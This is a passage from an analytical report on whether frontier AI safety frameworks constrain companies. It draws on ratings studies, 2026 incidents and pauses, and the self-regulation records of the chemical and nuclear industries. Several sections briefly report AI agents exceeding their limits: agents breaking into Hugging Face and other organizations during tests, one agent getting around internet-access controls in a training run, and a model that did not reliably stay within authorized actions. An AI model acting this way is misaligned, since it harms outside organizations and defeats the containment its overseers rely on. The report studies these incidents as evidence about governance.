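To assess the published safety frameworks as commitments, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all 12 against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and fall into four groups: finding risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

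The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion.

Weak frameworks are often defended on the grounds that the field is too young to do better, which is more convincing for risk analysis than for governance. On governance, a company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75 percent, but the median score was 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so inexperience with AI doesn't explain why eight of the 12 companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. On risk analysis, even the best practices combined would score only 39 percent, so it may be that nobody yet knows how to do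 it well.

Companies did much better at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 percent on that criterion. But nine scored zero on having a process to look for kinds of danger they hadn't already listed. The lack of such a process was one of Campos's complaints about the first RSP.

Campos co-wrote the study, and its standard comes from his earlier work, so it isn't surprising that companies score poorly against it. Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational, and they disclose that SaferAI, the organization where they worked, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The best practices that make up the 54 percent also may not be equally realistic. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Such a company can easily promise a great deal if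 it doesn't expect to build a model that would trigger the promise.

Like Wang and colleagues, they could not see what happens inside companies. They graded only the frameworks, so a careless company with a thorough framework would score higher than a careful one with a thin framework. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the report that normally accompanies a new model.

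Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it had dropped the first commitment and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had been a model that could, for instance, double the pace of AI progress seen between 2020 and 2024. The revised threshold is a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to check. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of the internal councils that reviewed its decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

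Such changes may reflect lessons learned, and internal practice may have stayed the same, but outsiders can't tell without an explanation. The order of events at xAI looks worse. Its draft framework set specific thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, dropped them. This comes close to the kind of evidence critics of frameworks need to make their case, though xAI could reply that a draft isn't binding.

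### Ratings from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a broader and more recent rating. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and companies' answers to a survey. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade for a safety framework was a B-.

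All three leaders scored slightly higher than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which gave them 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. Yet the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their promises to pause unilaterally. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company can score higher while promising less because the index also covers matters such as research and transparency. The institute also changed the set of companies and indicators between editions, so a rise of a few hundredths of a point is not evidence of improvement.

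The institute has taken a side in this debate. It organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". But it also found that companies had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so legislation may explain some of the recent improvement in these voluntary documents. That finding is awkward for campaigners who see frameworks purely as a way to avoid law.

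The three studies measure different things, but the order of the companies is similar.

| Company | Evidence of keeping the White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of the written framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety rank among nine companies, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 1st |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2nd |
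| Google | 77% | 20% | 3rd |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 4th |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 7th |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | 9th |

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks. All three studies rely heavily on what companies publish, which favors companies that publish a lot. None of them covers a case where a company had to decide whether to keep a promise that had become burdensome.

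### OpenAI and a Critical model

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had done so well in early tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for cyberattacks, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI tightened security around the model while testing continued, IT Brief New Zealand reported. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had rated a model Critical.

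In this case, a written commitment required action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most powerful cyber abilities, at a commercial cost. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, including long tasks unrelated to security.

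Two details suggest that the framework had some influence. OpenAI reported that Astra had crossed a threshold, even though crossing it was expensive and gave the company an incentive not to report it. OpenAI also began adding protections when it only suspected a Critical rating, earlier than the framework's wording required. This is hard to reconcile with Habryka's claim that the tests behind if-then commitments never became clear enough to trigger anything.

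But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before. Astra was not involved, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI would also have been in serious trouble if a customer had used Astra to break into a bank, even if the company had no framework. And the framework was no longer purely voluntary. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, although nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

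The commitment also left OpenAI to make the hardest judgment, which was when the safeguards were sufficient. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out the restricted model two days after announcing the rating. By then it was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was probably testing for this ability, and had a procedure ready when it found it, because of the framework, but the Hugging Face attack probably did more than the framework to make the response fast and strong.

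### The pauses of 2026

On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. The paused training was reinforcement learning to prepare models for release, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until August 28.

OpenAI announced this pause two weeks before it rated Astra Critical and restarted the large run four days before the rating, so the framework's formal trigger came after the pause had ended. OpenAI may have been acting on the spirit of the framework, since it already suspected that Astra was Critical, but it had also just discovered that it could lose control of its agents during a test.

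The next pause was even more clearly linked to an incident. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around controls on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause with agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Both reports attribute the decision to agents' actions rather than to a test of their capabilities.

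Anthropic is a clearer example of a company pausing work without a written commitment to do so. In February 2026 it removed from its RSP the promise to pause unilaterally, which critics had considered essential. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. A month later, in a post on its alignment and security work, Anthropic said it had halted cyber tests involving outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

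The commitment may still have been useful. Anthropic paused some activities for weeks, but the old promise could have required it to stop developing a model for as long as the protections took to build. Staff and procedures created under the earlier RSP may also have made the pause easier to carry out. Still, the case shows that a company can stop risky work when the danger is visible and embarrassing, even if no document requires it to.

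An accident lowers the payoff from racing rivals for a company that expects another break-in to bring lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. This may be why both companies paused without first getting the other to promise the same. Their restraint could fade as the memory of the accidents does, whereas a written commitment is supposed to hold even when nothing has recently gone wrong.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October public release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. The decision looks more like what defenders of frameworks hope for, because the company tested a model before release and held it back over the results.

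However, OpenAI's framework doesn't mainly test for a tendency to exceed instructions. The tendency could still matter under the framework, since a model as skilled at cyberattacks as Astra would be far more dangerous if it ignored limits, and OpenAI would find it harder to argue that its safeguards were sufficient. But a cautious company with no framework might well have made the same choice. Customers don't want an agent that does things they never authorized, and by late September OpenAI had spent two months explaining what its agents had done.

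### Accidents the frameworks did not prevent

The accidents that led to these pauses are evidence about the frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic came first and second in the ratings, and agents from both companies broke into other organizations' systems during tests meant to contain them. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so its grades don't reflect these events.

One explanation is that the frameworks were aimed at a different danger. Their thresholds mostly concern what a person might do with a powerful model, so many of the protections apply when a company releases one. OpenAI's framework does require a company-wide effort to control the risks of a model still in development, but only once the model is Critical, and OpenAI had given no model that rating before Astra. On this account, the company could have followed that rule exactly and the attack on Hugging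 Face would still have happened. Frameworks were also weakest in the area where these accidents occurred. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 6 percent on measures against losing control of a model.

California offers a different explanation in its lawsuit, where it alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If a court agrees, at least some of the right rules existed and the company didn't follow them. Better thresholds would help when the rules are inadequate, but a failure to follow them calls for outside verification.

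Nobody knows how many other accidents the companies prevented, so the ones that happened don't show that frameworks achieve nothing. Bengio and colleagues report that even leading companies often have no system for connecting incidents with their safety documents. Without such a system, a company can't easily learn whether an accident happened because it broke a rule, followed a bad one, or had none.

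### How a study could isolate a framework's effect

A framework's effect is hard to estimate by comparing companies that signed a pledge with companies that didn't, before and after the date of signing, because the two groups differ in other ways. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks, also work under different laws from OpenAI and sell to different customers. The three rounds of White House signatures don't help much either, because the first two were only two months apart and Apple was the only company in the third.

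Comparing risks within a single company avoids some of these problems. Suppose a new framework covers biological weapons but not fraud. In the year before the company adopts it, staff spend 10 days testing each model for each risk. The year after, they spend 30 days on biological weapons and 22 on fraud. Testing for biological weapons rose by 20 days, but testing for fraud also rose by 12, although the framework didn't cover it, perhaps because the company hired more testers. The difference, 8 days, is the best estimate of the framework's effect. That estimate would be too high if the company chose to cover biological weapons because it was already growing more worried about them, or if lawmakers were pressing it about the same risk.

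Weakened commitments offer a second way to test whether commitments affect what companies do. Google DeepMind once listed the evidence it would use to monitor models after release, then replaced the list with a general reference to monitoring. If its staff still collect the same evidence, the old wording probably wasn't the reason. If they stopped, the wording may have mattered, unless the company changed the text because it had already decided to stop. Someone with access to internal records could check whether the decision or the new wording came first.

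A third comparison, between models that score just below a threshold and models that score just above it, is not practical. A jump in protections at the threshold would probably be due to the framework, but there are too few models to compare, many thresholds have no number attached, and companies grade their own tests. OpenAI's decision to act on a suspicion about Astra was good for safety but would have made the comparison less clear.

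The most promising design would record a company's plans for a new model before the company knows the test results. The company would give an outside evaluator a sealed document stating the planned release date, safeguards and safety budget. After the tests, the evaluator would note what had changed and read internal messages to see whether staff cited the framework, a law, a recent accident or a customer's complaint. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept could do this if they also had access to planning documents. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which companies publicly report, six months after making a commitment, what they did differently because of it.

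A company could cheat by depositing a reckless plan and then appearing to restrain itself. The design would also miss any influence the framework had on the plan itself. If engineers expect a model to cross a threshold and build the safeguards early, the plan will already include them and nothing will change after the test. The evaluator would then record no effect, even though the framework had led the company to build safeguards, as its defenders say it does. To detect this influence, researchers would also need budgets and hiring records from before the company adopted the framework.

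## What self-regulation achieved in chemicals and nuclear power

The effects of self-regulation are much easier to measure in the American chemical industry than in AI. Since 1987 larger chemical plants have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and only some companies joined the industry's voluntary program, so researchers can compare members with non-members. Nuclear power has no such comparison group because nearly every operator joined its program at the start. But Rees studied that program closely in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it a success.

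### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to restore its own reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

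Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should set up, but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

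Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled one for this. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, since it limits how far competitors can jointly punish one of their own.

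In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, checked 192 member plants by calling them with nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which the program required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and that only 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

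### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox saw two ways such a program could fail. If an association cannot keep bad performers out, they may join to hide their poor performance behind its reputation, a problem economists call adverse selection. Members may also formally adopt the program but skip the expensive parts if nobody checks on them.

A shared label can also make it harder for outsiders to tell companies apart. Without one, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders identify the careless ones. Under Responsible Care, members all looked alike, and after an accident a member could cite the program as proof that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" and note that it works only while outsiders cannot measure what members do.

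The study examined what members did using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted chemicals by how dangerous they are, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. It then compared each plant's releases with those typical of plants of the same size, in the same branch of the industry and the same year.

Members were larger and better known than other firms, and dirtier than others in the same line of business. Adverse selection could explain this pattern, but dirty firms may instead have joined because they had the most to learn from the program.

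Members did not catch up after joining. Once the program began, non-members' yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for members. King and Lenox also measured how each firm changed relative to similar plants, allowing for its size, how well known it was, its focus on chemicals and how much it polluted to begin with. On that measure, members fell behind each year by about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes.

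This second result weakened when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. Members still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test has little power because it relies on the small number of firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that members had not improved faster than non-members, but much less confident that the program had slowed members' improvement. They also suggested that the program might have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and comparing members with non-members would not show any reduction the program caused in both groups.

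A harder problem is that firms chose whether to join, so their pollution may reflect their reasons for joining rather than the program's effect. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by relying on the fact that a firm joins as a whole, while each of its plants pollutes separately. Suppose pressure from local regulators on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey persuades Dow to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If the program works, plants like that one should become cleaner than similar plants outside the program. For firms with only one plant, the researchers used other predictors of membership, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the program existed.

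The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the firm's others. That may be wrong if engineers share what they learn, although the researchers' statistical tests did not reveal a problem.

They applied it to 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Before they corrected for self-selection, members' plants polluted about 24 percent more than other plants. After the correction, the gap was 5 percent, with a margin of error from 2 percent less to 12 percent more. Most of the original gap therefore came from the kind of firm that joined. When they estimated the effect for separate periods, members polluted 7 to 9 percent more in several of them, though significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. The average plant's pollution intensity was falling by 6 percent a year, so an increase of that size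 would cancel at least a year of progress. In the version published in 2013, which used a larger sample, their estimate of the increase rose to 15.1 percent.

The estimates vary too much to establish whether the program raised pollution, let alone by how much. But no version of either study found that it lowered pollution on average. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that firms treated joining as a substitute for reducing pollution.

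### Accidents were a different matter

The same two researchers found a much more favorable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, put the reduction at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

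The smaller figure is also easier to believe, because the larger one implies that members would otherwise have had more than 4 accidents per 100 plants a year. Li and colleagues counted 150 accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010, or about 0.7 per 100 plants a year. Their sample and period differ from the earlier study's, but the gap is wide.

Li and colleagues also found that membership made no significant difference to accidents in the later period they studied. They suggest that the program helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies had caught up by then.

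Responsible Care may have done more for accidents than for pollution because companies had more to gain from preventing accidents. An explosion kills a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and stops production. Toxic releases mostly harm the neighbors and cost the company little unless somebody notices. Preventing explosions was therefore closer to an assurance game, while cutting pollution was closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and Responsible Care had no penalties to change the payoffs.

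### What happened when auditors arrived

In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers, but these were not audits and did not identify regulatory breaches. In 2002 it approved a stricter system, under which every member had to be certified by an independent auditor from 2005 and renew the certification every three years. The auditors visited headquarters as well as plants, and members had to report performance data that the association posted on its website, as Quality Digest described.

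The new rule let researchers compare how members changed after 2005 with how non-members changed over the same years, so that anything affecting the whole industry would cancel out. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made this comparison for 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable average effect on emissions at 821 plants. An early draft of the emissions study had suggested larger cuts after certification, but the published results did not support this.

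These results are disappointing for anyone who expects outside verification to make a weak norm effective. The audits may still have helped, since serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement. But it is also plausible that they achieved little, because auditors certified that a company had a proper management system, and a plant can have excellent procedures and still have high emissions. Bromley and Powell would call this means-ends decoupling.

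The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still presents its audits as a strength. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that reduction is due to the program.

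ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a similar design but a better record. A company that adopts it sets its own environmental goals, and an outside auditor certifies its management system. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash called it a covenant with a "weak sword" because it requires audits but adds little public disclosure or punishment. In 2005 they nevertheless found that certified American facilities had improved their environmental performance, and Li and colleagues cite other research with similar findings. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec in which certified plants did worse.

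Audits seem to have helped under ISO 14001 but not under Responsible Care, even though Responsible Care let members choose a certificate based on the ISO standard. One difference is that facilities volunteer for ISO 14001, while Responsible Care imposed audits on companies that had joined years earlier for other reasons. Audits may be better at letting good performers prove themselves than at reforming bad ones. If so, the AI companies that volunteer for outside evaluation are probably the ones that need it least.

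### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying government rules would not guarantee safety and that the industry also had to set and police its own standards. That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

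Nuclear plant operators had a strong shared interest in making self-regulation work. Electricity can come from other sources, so after another accident politicians could close every nuclear plant in the country. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives (quoted in Taylor and Wolak 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). The companies also wanted to avoid stricter regulation.

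INPO sends teams to inspect each plant and the managers responsible for it, accredits training programs, and circulates lessons from mishaps. Rees found that INPO's influence depended heavily on embarrassment. It graded the plants and announced the best and worst performers at a yearly meeting of the industry's top executives. A chief executive who had ignored a plant manager's excuses for years might act quickly after hearing the plant's grade read out in front of his peers.

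If embarrassment did not move a plant manager, INPO could go to the chief executive and, if necessary, press for new managers. It did so at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's board came from the industry but rarely overruled the staff.

INPO had the backing of the NRC, the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could persuade companies more easily because they knew the NRC might step in if they refused.

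The threat of losing insurance may also have put pressure on plants, but the evidence is thin. A reader who had been through INPO inspections commented on a newsletter by Devanney that a plant without INPO's approval would have lost its insurance, which the utilities partly owned. Yet in 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, was still recommending that chronic poor performers face cancellation of their insurance, so insurers may have had this power but not used it much.

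INPO's assessments were also secret. INPO argued that plant staff would speak openly only in private. To keep its reports confidential, it spent nine years fighting a lawsuit backed by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. In 1985 a review by the industry's own leaders recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants, the only one of its recommendations that the industry rejected. Rees could study INPO's methods only because the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs nuclear plants, is a federal agency and had to release its copies of INPO documents.

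This secrecy complicates the case for publishing everything. INPO's judgments reached rival executives and the NRC, who understood them and could act on them. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", and the nuclear example suggests that these outsiders need not be the general public. But the public then has to trust them to do their job.

### How much credit does INPO deserve?

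Taylor and Wolak report that in the early 1970s, American nuclear plants produced less than half the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year. By 2010 they produced almost 91 percent. Taylor and Wolak also report no major accident at an American plant since Three Mile Island. A national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended INPO as a model for offshore drilling.

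The output figures are indirect evidence of safety. A plant that rarely breaks down produces more power, but so does one whose managers postpone repairs. Part of the increase also came before INPO existed.

The lack of accidents is weaker evidence for INPO than it sounds, because nobody expected many. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a claim that the NRC had put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50 percent. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that the true chance was 50 percent or, thanks to INPO, only 5 percent. After twenty years without an accident, the odds in favor of the lower figure would be 95 to 50, or a little under two to one, which is some support for INPO but far from proof.

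INPO's effect on safety is even harder to separate from the NRC's. Both responded to Three Mile Island at the same time and inspected the same plants, and there were no plants outside INPO with which to compare its members. By 2012 the NRC had about 4,000 staff and a budget of $1 billion a year. Even a lenient agency can frighten a company if it has the power to close a plant, so the improvement would clearly be INPO's work only if the NRC had done nothing. POGO came close to saying that the NRC had done nothing when it quoted an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself, but POGO was warning that plants were unsafe as a result.

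Foreign plants offer a rough comparison. In the mid-1980s INPO found that American plants were performing worse than those in Germany, France, Japan and Switzerland. Those countries had done better without belonging to INPO, so other arrangements could work. INPO responded by raising its own standards, as a good self-regulator should.

Both bodies missed some failures. In 1996 *Time* magazine reported that managers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had harassed employees who raised safety concerns. All three of the plant's reactors were shut down that year. In 2002 inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented this by following their own procedures.

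INPO and the NRC probably worked better together than either would have alone. INPO knew the plants and could demand excellence, while the NRC could compel a company that refused. This fits Rees's account, but the argument rests on his close study of how the two bodies behaved, since no statistical comparison is possible.

### Four conditions, applied to AI

The two industries suggest four conditions for effective self-regulation. AI companies meet most of them only in part.

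| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | None required | INPO and the NRC inspect every plant | Limited; two leading companies have agreed to embedded evaluators |
| Sanctions | Expulsion possible but never used | Embarrassment before peers, loss of managers, shutdown | No industry penalties; some state fines, and lawsuits not yet decided |
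| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong, since one accident threatens every plant | Partial; an accident alarms the public, but rivals may gain customers |
| Regulator in reserve | Agencies enforced their own rules, not the codes | The NRC can close a plant | European and state laws, but no US agency that licenses models |

Two industries can't show which of these conditions matters most, because nuclear power had all four and Responsible Care had only one in a strong form. Responsible Care's later history provides a little more evidence, since adding auditors without a credible threat of punishment made no measurable difference. For AI, this suggests that embedded evaluators will achieve much less if they can only write reports. They would come closer to INPO if their findings went to the chief executives of rival companies and to an agency that could stop a model's release.

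A shared reputation motivated both programs, but companies can protect a reputation by improving either their conduct or their image. King and Lenox observe that a fishing community whose stocks are collapsing has to catch fewer fish, whereas an industry with a bad name can work on its image instead. Responsible Care shows the danger of this, and critics of AI frameworks fear the same thing, which they call safety-washing. Nuclear companies were less able to rely on image, because advertising would not have saved them after a second meltdown.

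AI companies seem to share a reputation to some extent, since public alarm after the Hugging Face attack spread to the technology in general. But the states sued OpenAI and not its competitors. As long as customers and prosecutors can tell companies apart, each company has less reason to police the others, though more reason to behave well itself.

The regular meetings promised in the 2026 Accord could develop into a body like INPO, but the Accord does not provide for inspectors or grades. Antitrust law may also discourage the signatories from punishing one another, as it discouraged the chemical companies, unless legislators permit it or a regulator does the punishing.

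### Where the analogy breaks down

Taylor and Wolak point out that nuclear companies could not earn much more by taking more risks, because government agencies regulated their prices. They warn that changes in the electricity market since then have weakened this protection. An AI company stands to gain far more from racing alone than a utility ever did from cutting corners, so it would take a larger penalty to hold it back.

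Taylor and Wolak's comparison with banking is also discouraging. Politicians could imagine doing without nuclear power, but they regarded the financial system as essential, and this protected banks from the worst consequences of the 2008 crisis. Banks therefore had less reason to restrain each other. AI is becoming more like banking as more companies and governments depend on it. A serious accident might bring new rules and lawsuits without threatening the existence of every AI company, and the "hostage" argument would then be much weaker.

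AI has one advantage over chemicals in that only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Their chief executives could all meet in one room, and each would notice if another stopped attending. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, and more than a thousand other firms stayed outside it. AI keeps this advantage only while the leading companies are few and the same governments can regulate them. Unlike a nuclear plant, which cannot move abroad, a model released by a company in another country can be downloaded by anyone.

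INPO's inspectors also knew how a reactor should be run and could recognize bad practice in a control room. Its first head, Dennis Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and the US Navy had been running reactors for a quarter of a century. Nobody has comparable experience of controlling highly capable AI agents, and an evaluator who learns how to judge one model may face a very different one within months. AI companies could copy INPO's inspections and annual meetings fairly quickly, but the inspectors would still be working out what to look for.

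## Whether voluntary norms delay laws or prepare them

The nuclear industry regulated itself alongside an agency that could close a plant. No US agency has comparable power over AI models, and much of the dispute about voluntary norms is over whether they make such an agency more or less likely. Critics fear that pledges will displace law by reducing either the demand for binding rules or their chance of passing. Defenders expect lawmakers to use the pledges as a first draft for later statutes.

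### How much displacement a norm can afford

A voluntary norm can reduce expected harm even if it makes a law less likely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the norm removes 5 percent of some harm and the law would remove 40 percent. Without the norm, the law has a 30 percent chance of passing, so the expected reduction is 12 percent (0.3 × 40). With the norm, the law's chance of passing is q. The norm removes 5 percent in any case and the law would remove another 35, so the expected reduction is 5 + 35q percent. This is less than 12 percent only if the norm cuts the law's chance from 30 percent to below 20.

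The answer depends heavily on how likely the law was without the norm. If the law had a 60 percent chance of passing, the norm could lower that by only about 6 percentage points before it did more harm than good. If the law had less than a 12.5 percent chance, the norm would be worth having even if it eliminated that chance. Two people who agree that a pledge would lower a bill's chances by 10 points can therefore disagree about whether to support it, because one thinks the bill is close to passing and the other thinks it is very unlikely to pass.

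A much smaller drop in the law's chance of passing is enough to make a weak norm worse than none. If the norm removes only 1 percent of the harm, a drop of 2 percentage points is enough.

A norm might also postpone a law without preventing it. Suppose a law is certain to arrive in seven years, and a norm removes 5 percent of the harm in each of those years. If each year of delay after that adds harm equal to 35 percent of a year's total, the norm breaks even when it delays the law by one year. If the law was only two years away, the norm breaks even at a delay of about three and a half months. This calculation assumes that every year is equally dangerous. If AI models grow more dangerous each year, a delay does more harm than calculated, because it leaves later, more dangerous years without a law.

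Nobody has measured q for AI, but there are experiments on whether corporate promises change what people want from government, economic models of companies that restrain themselves to head off a law, and several AI statutes that can be compared with the companies' own frameworks.

### Do people lose interest in a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz provide the strongest evidence for displacement in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). They surveyed American voters, environmental activists and government officials on six environmental questions, such as whether the government should ban the sale of bluefin tuna. They then asked respondents to suppose that tuna companies had voluntarily agreed to stay out of some of the waters where the fish live, and repeated the question. They varied the share of companies that took part (all or half) and the share of the waters those companies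 avoided (40 or 20 percent). *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) contains the full wording and many of the results.

Malhotra and colleagues measured support for regulation on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, an ambitious industry-wide program lowered support by 20 or 21 points across three issues, and a modest one lowered it by 13 to 16. When only half the companies took part, support fell by 3 points at most. Among 1,722 people who had signed a climate change petition, the ambitious industry-wide program lowered support by 17 to 19 points and the modest one by 10 to 13, while programs with half the companies had almost no effect. Voters and officials also became less keen on strict regulation, especially when every company joined.

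The number of companies that joined mattered more than how much they promised. Among the activists, expanding a program from half the industry to all of it lowered support for a law by 11 to 18 points, while making a modest industry-wide program ambitious lowered it by 4 to 8. A company that wants to avoid a law would therefore do better to sign up its rivals than to promise more itself. This is a problem for defenders of voluntary norms, because a pledge that every company signs is best for coordination but also reduces support for a law more than a partial one does.

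The difference between the effects of half-industry and industry-wide programs comes partly from the study's design, since each person saw both versions and could compare them. When the researchers used only the first issue and first scenario each Audubon respondent saw, a program with half the companies lowered support by 6 to 8 points, and an industry-wide program still lowered it by at least twice as much.

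These results may not fully apply to AI. Respondents had to assume that the companies kept their agreements. If every tuna company stays out of 40 percent of the waters, a ban would save fewer fish, so it is reasonable to want it less. The public may be less confident that AI companies will keep their promises. Most of the proposed laws were also drastic, such as a ban on plastic food containers, and someone who no longer wants a ban may still want companies to disclose what they do. Finally, most of the officials worked in local government (about three-quarters of the first group and 80 percent of the second), and fewer than 150 of the 1,531 worked at the federal level.

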